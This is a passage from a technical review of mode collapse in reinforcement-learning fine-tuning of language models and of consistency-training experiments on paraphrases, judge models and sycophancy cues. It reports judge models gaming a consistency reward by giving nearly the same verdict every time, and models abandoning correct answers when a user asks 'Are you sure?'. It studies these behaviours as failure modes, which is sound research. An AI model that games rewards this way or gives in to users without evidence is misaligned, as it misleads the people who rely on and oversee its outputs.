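$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(R(y_1)-R(y_2))/\beta}$$

The final odds are therefore the reference model's odds times a factor that depends only on the reward gap and $\beta$.

Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 72% and 8%, and gives wrong answers the other 20%. A checker awards 1 for either correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model gives wrong answers a total probability of about 0.001% and the two correct answers about 90% and 10%. The odds between the correct answers remain 9 to 1, as they would at any other $\beta$. In this example, the objective removes only the variety that came from errors. It doesn't reduce the imbalance between the correct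 answers, so eight samples from the optimal model will all be the same 43% of the time.

A small difference in reward can change the odds greatly. If one answer scores 0.1 higher than another and $\beta$ is 0.01, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Yet a gap of 0.1 can reflect a very slight preference. Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(R(y_1)-R(y_2))})$. Under this model, a gap of 0.1 means that raters choose the higher-scored answer 52.5% of the time.

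| $\beta$ | Factor for a reward gap of 0.1 | Final share of the better-scored answer, from 50% | Final share, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 99.96% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | practically 100% | practically 100% |

At $\beta = 1$, a model that starts out evenly split ends up with the same split as the raters. Smaller values of $\beta$ exaggerate the raters' split. Only the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ matters, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

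### Collapse as the target of training

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue from this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that developers often specify a collapsed model without meaning to. The gradient of the penalized objective always points toward a smaller divergence from $\pi^*$, so training pushes the model to match $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ has nearly all its probability on one answer, more computing power, better data and a better optimizer will only bring the model closer to collapse. $\pi^*$ is this concentrated when $\beta$ is small and rewards vary, and also when rewards are equal but the reference model already strongly favors one answer.

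The formula also gives the one value of $\beta$ at which a common answer and a rarer answer with a higher reward are equally likely. This value is the reward gap divided by the difference between the answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. If the gap is 0.1 and the common answer is 9 times as likely under the reference model, the value is 0.1/ln 9, or about 0.046. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two groups of good options, which had rewards of 0.75 and 1. They calculated that the preference should switch between the groups at $\beta = 0.132$, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Reward gaps and odds differ from prompt to prompt, so no single $\beta$ can make the good answers equally likely on every prompt.

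Their experiment with a language model fits the theory less well. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with a single answer. In most of them it was 1, which the model was already more likely to produce before training. But in theory, equal rewards should leave the odds of 1 and 2 unchanged. Unless those odds were extreme to begin with, something in the training process must have added to the collapse. Any run that settled on 2 moved against the initial odds. This is a reason to doubt GX-Chen and colleagues' claim, in the 2026 version of the paper, that the objective induces collapse whatever algorithm optimizes it. The objective can be enough to cause collapse, but it may not be the only cause.

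### Why the direction of the penalty does not settle the matter

A language model can represent several peaks at once, so fitting it to a target $p$ with several peaks need not reduce variety, whichever direction of the KL divergence developers minimize. The reverse KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, and the forward KL, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \pi)$, both reach zero when the model matches the target. A popular explanation nevertheless blames the direction for lost variety. Textbooks call the reverse KL "mode-seeking" and the forward KL "mass-covering", and usually illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, and minimizing the forward KL stretches it across both. The curve has to make one of these errors because it has only one peak.

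In RLHF, moreover, the KL term is a penalty for leaving the reference model, and reversing its direction changes the target. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for a forward penalty:

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so odds of 9 to 1 between them again stay at 9 to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.01$ the higher-reward answer ends with a probability of 95% under this penalty, compared with 99.995% under the reverse penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$, its probability under this penalty rises to 99.5%.

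The direction of the KL penalty matters in this example, since half a percent is far more than one part in 10⁴³. GX-Chen and colleagues perhaps understate this when they say that coverage depends mainly on other factors. But they are right that a forward penalty does not guarantee coverage, and that nobody can predict the result without knowing the rewards, the reference odds and $\beta$. They also point out that some implementations of GRPO may have estimated the forward KL by accident, so developers may not know which penalty they used.

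### How updates favour the more common answer

Without a KL penalty, training only maximizes expected reward, also called expected return. The best model then always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if another scores almost as high. If several answers tie for the highest score, the objective doesn't determine how often the model gives each one, because every split earns the same expected reward.

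Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training closes it anyway. They give each answer its own adjustable score and follow the gradient of expected reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, and its advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the model's current average, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

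The probabilities appear on the right because the model learns from its own samples. An answer it gives nine times as often as another gets nine times as many updates.

If a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 45% and 5% and a wrong answer 50%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0, both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The log-odds between them therefore grow at a rate of 0.5 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.2. Solving the equation numerically shows that the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 80 to 1 by the time the wrong answer falls to 1%, and to about 250 to 1 by the time it falls to 0.1%. A common answer can even gain on a better one for a while. If the 5% answer earns 1 and the 45% answer earns 0.9, probability times advantage is 0.03 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so the odds at first move further toward the worse answer.

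Sinha and colleagues describe this collapse as exponential and inevitable, even with equal rewards, but their equation supports a weaker claim. As wrong answers disappear, the average reward approaches 1 and the advantages approach zero, so the drift slows. In the example, each further tenfold cut in wrong answers multiplies the odds by only about three. If every answer the model gives earns the same reward, there is no drift. They also say the equation holds with KL regularization, but their proof has no KL term. Adding one keeps the odds at 9 to 1 at the optimum.

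Whether expected return is the cause is also debatable. The natural policy gradient, an update rule that removes the factor $p_i$, maximizes the same expected reward but leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged. The favouritism toward common answers therefore comes from combining this objective with ordinary gradient ascent. It still matters in practice because developers mostly use ordinary gradients. In a test on a grid, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another with the same reward. Under GRPO with an entropy bonus, samples reached both goals early in training, but by the end nearly 100% reached the goal with 35 paths. Choosing among the paths at random would have given odds of 5 to 1. Answers in ordinary language probably differ in the same way, since some can be worded in many more ways than others.

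Random sampling can reduce variety even when the average update is zero. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study a small network that learns to find paths through a graph and earns a reward of 1 for any valid path. They analyse a basic policy gradient, which raises the probability of rewarded choices without subtracting an average reward. Suppose a perfectly accurate network gives two valid next steps 50% each. With a learning rate of 1, one update changes the split to 73 to 27 in favour of whichever step the network sampled. Each step's probability is still 50% when averaged over the two possible draws, but either draw leaves the network less balanced. Wang and colleagues prove that, without a KL penalty, the expected distance from an even split never shrinks from one update to the next. In their experiment,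 the network ended up with one path for each pair of points, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued.

GRPO avoids this drift on problems the model always answers correctly, because it makes no update when all rewards in a group are equal. Noise still affects the split between correct answers when a group also contains a wrong one.

Wang and colleagues also trained the network with Q-learning, which teaches it to predict future reward and treats every valid next step as equally valuable. The network reached high accuracy and its outputs stayed varied. The comparison suggests that the choice of training method affects variety, but Q-learning worked only with rewards for individual steps, so the two methods learned from different reward signals.

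Turner and Einhorn had already blamed the update rule in a forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with "wedding" for a reward of 1 or "party" for 0.5, and PPO keeps raising the probability of "wedding" toward 100%. Their proposed rule would stop at about 62%. One commenter objected that developers want total collapse when the choice is between saving a life and committing murder. That seems right, so concentration is a fault only when the rejected answers were worth keeping. Turner later concluded from experimental evidence that RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had thought.

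### Why nonzero probability does not prevent collapse

The formula for $\pi^*$ gives every option some probability if the reference model does and $\beta$ is above zero, because a positive probability times an exponential is never zero. This appears to contradict the case for collapse.

But a probability can be positive and still too small to matter. In the example with two answers that start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.1 and $\beta = 0.01$ leave the lower-reward answer with a probability of about 0.0045%. It would have about a 4% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. At $\beta = 0.001$, it would practically never appear.

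Raising the temperature recovers such answers only when the gap is modest. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to choose evenly among options, they gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the favourite's raw score led by more than 14 natural-log units, or odds of over a million to 1. A temperature of 2 would reduce these odds to about 1,100 to 1. Reducing them to 2 to 1 would take a temperature of about 20, far above what the providers' interfaces allow.

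Training may also stop short of the optimum. Wang and colleagues show that under a KL penalty, a model can settle at a point where some options have the probabilities given by the formula and others have exactly zero. A network's probabilities rarely reach exactly zero, but an answer that has become very rare is almost never sampled, so almost no update can restore its probability.

### What preference data add

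In RLHF, rewards come from human comparisons, which can favour familiar answers before any reinforcement learning starts. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use the term "typicality bias" for annotators' systematic preference for text that feels familiar, a tendency known from cognitive psychology. They found this bias in preference datasets and argue that it plays a central role in mode collapse.

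A simple way to represent the bias is to add $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ to the reward, so that a response scores higher if the reference model already considers it likely. If $R_0$ is the reward without the bias, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_0(y)/\beta}$$

The odds between answers of equal quality change. When $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent is 2, and odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1, as they would when sampling at a temperature of 0.5. When $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the exponent is 6, and the same odds become more than 500,000 to 1. A slight preference for familiar answers can therefore have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak.

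Collecting more comparisons does not solve this. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that annotators favour responses that are likely under base models, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that perfectly predicted the annotators' choices would reproduce this bias.

Disagreement between raters causes a different problem. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that when raters disagree because of hidden context, an ordinary reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, given unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a fully flexible model. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to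 another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users who give feedback have high incomes and prefer an answer that omits the grant, while 20% have low incomes and prefer one that mentions it. The Bradley–Terry model turns this split into a reward gap of ln 4, or about 1.39. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the optimal model omits the grant with odds of $4^{1/\beta}$ to 1. These odds are 4 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, which matches the split among users. At $\beta = 0.1$ they are about a million to one, so the model almost never gives the minority's preferred answer, although nothing about the question makes that answer wrong.

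Comparisons also omit how much each answer matters to a person. If reading about the grant leaves a high-income student 1 unit worse off and a low-income student 10 units better off, then mentioning it is better on average by 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). The reward still ranks it lower, because each comparison records only which answer won. A near-zero gap in reward can mean either that raters were indifferent or that two equal camps felt strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of scores for each answer instead of one, which would at least make such disagreements visible.

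### Telling the causes apart

The objective, the data and the optimizer can each reduce variety, and a developer who sees only the finished model may not be able to tell which did. The cause is easier to find on a small task with a known list of answers, where the developer can measure the reference model's probabilities and the rewards and calculate $\pi^*$. If the trained model matches $\pi^*$, and $\pi^*$ is itself collapsed, the objective is enough to explain the result. Changing $\beta$ should then move the model's odds by the predicted amount, as it did in GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation.

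If a model has collapsed much further than $\pi^*$, the optimizer is probably part of the cause. The clearest sign would be training runs with different random seeds settling on different answers with equal rewards, because all the runs share one target. Another would be a model settling on a common answer when a rarer one scores higher and $\beta$ is small enough for $\pi^*$ to favour the rarer one. By this reasoning, the experiment with 1 and 2 shows at least some effect of the optimizer. A stronger test would give two optimizers exactly the same rewards and KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues' comparison did not do.

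To detect an effect of the data, researchers could change the comparisons while keeping the objective and optimizer fixed. To test for typicality bias, they could take answers that experts judge equally good, check whether the reward model scores the familiar ones higher, remove that preference, and train again. To test for hidden disagreement, they could train a separate reward model on each group of raters. If these models favour different answers, the groups disagree in a way that the single reward did not show.

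The stage of training at which variety falls only partly identifies the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced it. DPO trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it is derived from the same KL-penalized objective, so the data, objective and optimizer all change at this stage. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some model families lose most of their variety earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. That stage uses no reward, so neither maximizing expected return nor a weak KL penalty can explain the loss.

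Researchers can sometimes trace a repeated output to particular training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, with a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. This is strong evidence that the data supplied the pattern, but it doesn't show how much later training amplified it. Measuring that would require comparing the pattern's frequency before and after each training stage.

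## Experiments that train for the same answer across paraphrases

Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs, so a doctor should get the same answer about an X-ray by asking "Is there pleural effusion?" or "Is pleural fluid present?" For one image, MedGemma-4B, a Google medical model that takes images and text, gave "yes" a probability of 99.98% for the first question but 35% for the second, so its answer changed from "yes" to "no." Sadanandan and Behzadan found that rewording reversed the model's answer on 23 of 158 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays (14.6%).

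The flip rate is the share of questions on which rewording changes the answer. Some researchers count pairs of wordings instead. If one of four paraphrases changes the answer, the question counts fully toward the rate per question, but only one pair in four counts toward the rate per pair. Testing more paraphrases tends to raise the rate per question, so flip rates from different studies are hard to compare. Neither rate measures changes in probability that leave the answer the same. Sadanandan and Behzadan measure these with the margin difference, the average gap between the log-odds under two wordings. MedGemma's was 1.63, enough to move a probability from 50% to 84%.

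### Training MedGemma to agree with itself

To reduce the flips, Sadanandan and Behzadan used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed. They added the matrices only to the part of the model that processes language. The matrices amounted to about 0.1% of the model's parameters.

When the model was trained on the symmetric KL loss alone, it collapsed to answering "Yes" after a single pass through the training data. Accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%, because "yes" was the right answer to half of the test questions. The paper doesn't report how many runs collapsed, so the result shows that collapse can happen but not how often.

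In the collapsed model, the margin difference fell to nearly zero. The loss did not require this, since it can approach zero while the margin difference stays at 1.63. Such a model scores almost perfectly on both flip rate and margin difference, the measures that Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend reporting before deployment, so the collapse shows only in its accuracy.

They then added an accuracy term, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They applied it to both wordings and gave it the same weight as the agreement term. They trained on 500 pairs of questions and tested on the original 158 questions and on 250 from PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays that they had not used in training.

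| Test set | Training | Flip rate | Margin difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 158 questions | None | 14.6% | 1.63 | 84.2% |
| Original 158 questions | Agreement only | 0% | Near 0 | About 50% |
| Original 158 questions | Agreement and labels | 4.4% | 0.33 | 82.3% |
| PadChest, 250 questions | None | 13.6% | 1.08 | 66.4% |
| PadChest, 250 questions | Agreement and labels | 7.8% | 0.35 | 69.4% |

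With labels, the model said "yes" to 76 of the original questions and "no" to 82, close to the correct 79 of each. It became more consistent without collapsing into a single answer, and part of the gain carried over to images from another source.

The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The drop from 84.2% to 82.3% is a difference of three questions. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the change that runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 6. A test this small can't rule out a loss that would matter in a clinic. The gain on PadChest could also be due to chance.

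The experiment also doesn't show how much the agreement term contributed, because training on the right answer for both wordings already makes the two answers more likely to match. Sadanandan and Behzadan say that giving the accuracy term more weight in preliminary runs led to smaller gains in consistency, which suggests that the agreement term helps. But they give no results for a model trained on labels alone.

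### Why labels remove the constant solution

Cross-entropy distinguishes between models that an agreement loss scores the same. Suppose that half of the right answers are "yes". A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 99% has an average cross-entropy of 2.31 per question, because its loss is high whenever the right answer is "no". A model that always gives "yes" a probability of 50% has 0.69, the lowest possible value for a model that gives "yes" the same probability on every question. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% each time has 0.11.

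Cross-entropy, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so training on labels could in principle protect calibration as well as accuracy. But a model can memorize 500 training pairs and become overconfident on new ones.

Labels also guard against errors from pairs that are not really paraphrases. "Is there evidence of pneumothorax?" and "Can you rule out pneumothorax?" both ask about a collapsed lung, but their right answers are opposite. An agreement loss would reward the model for giving both questions the same answer, while labels would train it to answer them differently.

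MedGemma's internal activity gives some evidence for this risk. Sadanandan and Behzadan identified a feature, a recurring pattern of activity in the network, that was strongly active on four questions about whether a condition was present and inactive on four about ruling it out. The feature's activity also changed between the two wordings of the pleural effusion question. When they cancelled that change, the log-odds of "yes" rose from −0.625 to 2.0 and the answer went back to "yes". The feature therefore seems to mark a useful distinction, but it also contributed to an unwanted flip. Training the model to ignore it could prevent the flip and remove the distinction as well. The evidence comes from a few questions about one image and an intervention on one other case, and Sadanandan and Behzadan did not test the trained model on questions about ruling a condition out.

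### Judge models trained on their own verdicts

Developers who have no labels often use pseudo-labels from the model itself. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) did this with judge models, which decide whether another model's response breaks a set of rules. The paper used 57 rules, simplified from OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

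In one example, a chatbot tells a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, as the judge, found a violation when it was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules. If breaking any one rule breaks the ruleset, these verdicts can't both be right. The six judges tested gave contradictory verdicts like these on roughly 10 to 30% of scenarios with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57. They were nearly always more lenient when they had the full set.

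Liao and colleagues trained two models with GRPO to bring the verdict on the full ruleset into line with the verdicts on single rules. The target came from the original model, which judged each rule separately, twice. A "yes" (the response breaks the rules) then earned a reward of

$$r(\text{yes}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{57} (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the two verdicts on rule $i$ that were "yes". One stray "yes" among the 114 verdicts is enough to make this reward 0.5, and stray ones on two different rules make it 0.75. With so many rules, "yes" is often a safe bet.

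Training reduced Gemma-4-31B's share of inconsistent verdicts from 70.9% to 37.5% on 500 held-out scenarios. It also substantially reduced inconsistency in the smaller Qwen3-8B, but that model then answered "yes" almost every time it was given the full ruleset.

| Measure after training | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed verdicts on single rules | 3.7% | 10.3% |
| Changed verdicts on the full ruleset | 36.4% | 81.6% |
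| Verdicts given on the full ruleset | "Yes", "no" and "unsure" | Almost always "yes" |

Liao and colleagues checked for two kinds of gaming. First, a judge could become consistent by changing its verdicts on single rules to match its verdict on the full set. To discourage this, they kept the targets fixed and penalized changes on single-rule prompts, and few of those verdicts changed in either model. Second, a judge could give the same verdict to everything. Their verdict counts rule this out for Gemma but show that Qwen came close to it. The single-rule check could not have caught this, because Qwen's answers to single-rule prompts still varied.

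Qwen's gain in consistency implies that the combined single-rule verdict was "yes" for a large share of scenarios, because Qwen's nearly constant answer could not otherwise have matched it so often. This makes Gemma's result harder to judge. If the combined verdict was "yes" on at least 62.5% of scenarios, a judge that always output "yes" would have done as well as the trained Gemma. Comparing Gemma with such a judge would be a stronger check than counting its verdicts. Gemma does show some sign of a more useful improvement, since its reasoning grew from about 1,600 to 2,200 tokens and covered the individual rules in more depth.

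Two training choices left room for collapse. Liao and colleagues switched off the usual KL penalty on prompts with the full ruleset, where Qwen's verdicts collapsed. They also selected the version of each model with the lowest inconsistency on a separate set of scenarios, a criterion that a model can meet by always giving the same verdict. Gemma did not collapse under the same procedure, perhaps because it is larger and can work through the 57 rules, which gives it another way to earn the reward.

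Even a judge that avoids collapse may be consistent in the wrong direction. The training target is the stricter single-rule verdict, which may be the wrong one to keep because rules can legitimately affect how a reader understands the rules around them. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid. They also rewrote the ruleset to state which rules take priority, without retraining the judge. Two revised versions made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios newly consistent, and made 4.0% newly inconsistent.

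### Training on many wordings with labels

When labels are available throughout training, unreliable gains seem to be a bigger problem than collapse. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), compared several methods on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written prompt templates, and then tested them on 11 datasets with unfamiliar tasks.

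One method added a penalty on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's average word probabilities under different templates. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ with midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$, this divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p \,\|\, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the symmetric KL loss has no upper limit. If a model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 73% for one paraphrase and 27% for another, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.11 and the symmetric KL loss is 0.46. A few extreme disagreements therefore can't dominate training. A model that gives the same output for every question still has a divergence of zero, so training with this loss requires labels as much as training with the KL loss does.

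The results depended heavily on the model. On Llama3.1-8B, the Jensen–Shannon penalty gave the best accuracy and consistency. On both Qwen models, it did worse than training on a single template. The two Llama models had unusually low divergence on the tasks and templates they had trained on, but this advantage disappeared on new ones. Sadrieh tuned the penalty's strength on only one of the four models, so tuning it separately for the others might have improved their results.

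Sadrieh's own approach works with gradients rather than comparing outputs. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change that training would make to each parameter. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of the update. Prompt-TIES, one of two versions of the approach, discards the smallest fifth of each template's changes. For each parameter, it then averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. Every gradient comes from labelled answers, so the method does not reward a model just for answering consistently, which it could do by giving every question the same answer.

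On the two smallest models, merging gradients in this way roughly halved the variation in a question's score across templates. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA. Mixing all the templates at random worked well for accuracy but did not reliably reduce this variation.

A model's answers can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Sadrieh examined six two-choice questions that a model trained on mixed templates had answered especially erratically. After Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, but on at least one that answer was wrong. Sadrieh's main measure excludes questions that a model gets wrong under every template, so that a model gets no credit for failing consistently. But this means a question that goes from sometimes right to always wrong drops out of the average,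 which can make the model look more stable when it has become worse. Comparing all methods on one fixed set of questions would avoid this.

An agreement loss sometimes adds nothing. In *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, Basu (2026) trained a small classifier to sort requests to an AI assistant by what the user wants, with eight labelled examples per category. Adding a loss for agreement between altered versions of each request made training take more than three times as long, while accuracy went from 91.6% to 90.9% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, both within noise. Basu's explanation is that the classifier's ordinary training already pulls examples from the same category together. The altered requests may also have been poor paraphrases, since Basu made them by swapping, deleting and repeating words. On a second dataset consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%, but this result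 deserves little weight because both versions were right only about 22% of the time, against 55% for the same kind of classifier elsewhere in the paper.

Basu's application also shows why consistency can be useful even without accuracy. The assistant stores a plan for each category and reuses it, so if the classifier always files requests to check email under the same wrong label, the assistant can still find the right plan. But a classifier that put every request in one category would be perfectly consistent and useless. Basu therefore also scores how well each category separates one kind of request from the others, and such a classifier would score zero.

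### Matching answers without changing probabilities

If the only problem is that random draws differ, developers can make answers agree without any training. The method of de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, uses the same random numbers for both wordings. To choose a token, the software adds a random number $g_i$ to the log-probability of each candidate $i$ and picks the highest total:

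$$k = \arg\max_i\, (\log p_i + g_i)$$

When the $g_i$ come from a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, each token comes up with exactly its assigned probability. Two wordings that both give rain a 60% chance then produce the same answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for independent draws, and the forecast stays at 60%. If one wording gives 60% and the other 35%, the answers match 75% of the time instead of 47%. The probabilities still drift between wordings, but fewer users would notice.

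De Mijolla and colleagues tested four open models on 300 questions and made each model's answers more similar across rewordings, by more than 10% in some cases. Their best version also combined the model's probabilities across several rewordings of each prompt, which takes more computation and changes the probabilities. Always choosing the most likely token made answers more similar still, but removes the variety that sampling provides.

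Shared random numbers can't correct a model's mistaken belief, so a user who asks once is as likely as before to get a wrong answer. The method suits cases where the model's probabilities are already sound and a developer wants different users, or the same user on different days, to get matching answers.

### Missing tests of calibration, variety and evidence

None of these experiments measured how consistency training affected calibration, the variety of valid answers to one prompt, or the response to new evidence. Liao and colleagues counted verdicts across many scenarios, which can reveal a model that gives the same verdict whatever the scenario, but not a loss of variety on a single prompt. Sadrieh always took the model's most likely token, so the scores don't measure variety between samples.

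Basu measured calibration for the ordinary classifier but not for the version with the agreement loss. On the first dataset, the ordinary classifier's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.515. Basu attributes this gap to overconfidence, but the paper's other results suggest underconfidence, since the classifier was right 92% of the time while its confidence was below 60% on nearly all requests.

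Testing MedGemma's calibration would require no new training, because the log-odds already give a probability for every answer and the answer key shows which answers were right. Accuracy on a balanced test partly measures whether the model uses evidence, since a model that ignores the image scores only 50%. But accuracy doesn't show whether the model changes its probability by the right amount when the evidence changes. A researcher could test that by adding a relevant clinical note to the same question and comparing how much the note changes the probability before and after consistency training.

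## Experiments that train models to ignore misleading cues

Developers can train a model to ignore a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong guess at the answer, by recording its responses to prompts without the cue and training it to respond the same way when the cue is added. If the recorded responses differ from question to question, the model can't meet the training objective by giving every question the same answer. But it also learns to repeat, when the cue is present, any mistakes it makes without it.

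### Copying the clean answer

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which requires no answer key, and applied it to GPT-3.5. The researchers first saved the model's responses to 10,000 multiple-choice questions, with written reasoning in half of the responses. They then added to each question a remark suggesting a randomly chosen answer. Finally, they fine-tuned the model to give its saved response to the altered question.

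If $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the cued prompt and $\pi_0$ the original model, the average loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')\big] = H\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the original responses, which training can't change. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives every response the same probability with the cue as it originally gave without the cue, which is distribution-level invariance. The equation holds only if developers sample the saved responses at a temperature of 1, as Chua and colleagues did. At a lower temperature, the model's most likely answers would be too common among the targets, and training would sharpen the distribution.

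BCT helps only where the model behaves better on clean prompts than on cued ones. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time on cued prompts. If it is right 80% of the time on clean prompts, perfect training would raise its accuracy on cued prompts to 80%. If it is right only 30% of the time on clean prompts, the same training would lower its accuracy on cued prompts to 30%.

Chua and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pointed to it. They trained the model with only one kind of cue, suggested answers, and then tested it on new tasks with nine kinds of cue. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on its own responses to prompts without misleading cues.

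| Cue | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Same question earlier in the prompt, with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43% | 38% | 27% |

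The "Are you sure?" row gives the share of correct answers that the model dropped when the user questioned them. That share fell from 50% to 17%, so the model gave way without evidence much less often, even though its training had not included this cue. The test started only from correct answers, so it doesn't show whether the model would still correct a wrong one.

BCT did little to reduce the influence of wrong arguments, perhaps because the model copies their reasoning instead of just favoring the answer they support. It did not reduce the effect of option order, for which no clean prompt exists because the options have to come in some order. Accuracy on clean prompts fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, about the same as the control's 61.1%, so the loss probably comes from fine-tuning a model on its own output and not from the cues.

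### Copying the clean internal state

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a method of their own, activation consistency training (ACT). As a language model processes a prompt, it keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer of the network adds to that list. Researchers call this running record the residual stream. ACT records it while the original model reads the clean prompt, and then trains the model to reproduce it while reading the cued prompt:

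$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\| h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x) \big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers for token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $\theta_0$ denotes the original parameters. The average covers all layers but only the tokens at the end that both prompts share. If the user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before a question, the shared tokens are those of the question. The loss doesn't involve the response.

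Before training any models, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean record into the model while it read the cued prompt. This made Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, avoid the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying the record at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%, so the cue's influence seems to pass through many layers.

BCT and ACT change a model in different ways. In a test on Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the model's activations for clean and cued prompts less alike, while ACT hardly reduced the BCT loss. A model can evidently give the same answer to both prompts without processing them the same way.

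### Better resistance and more refusals

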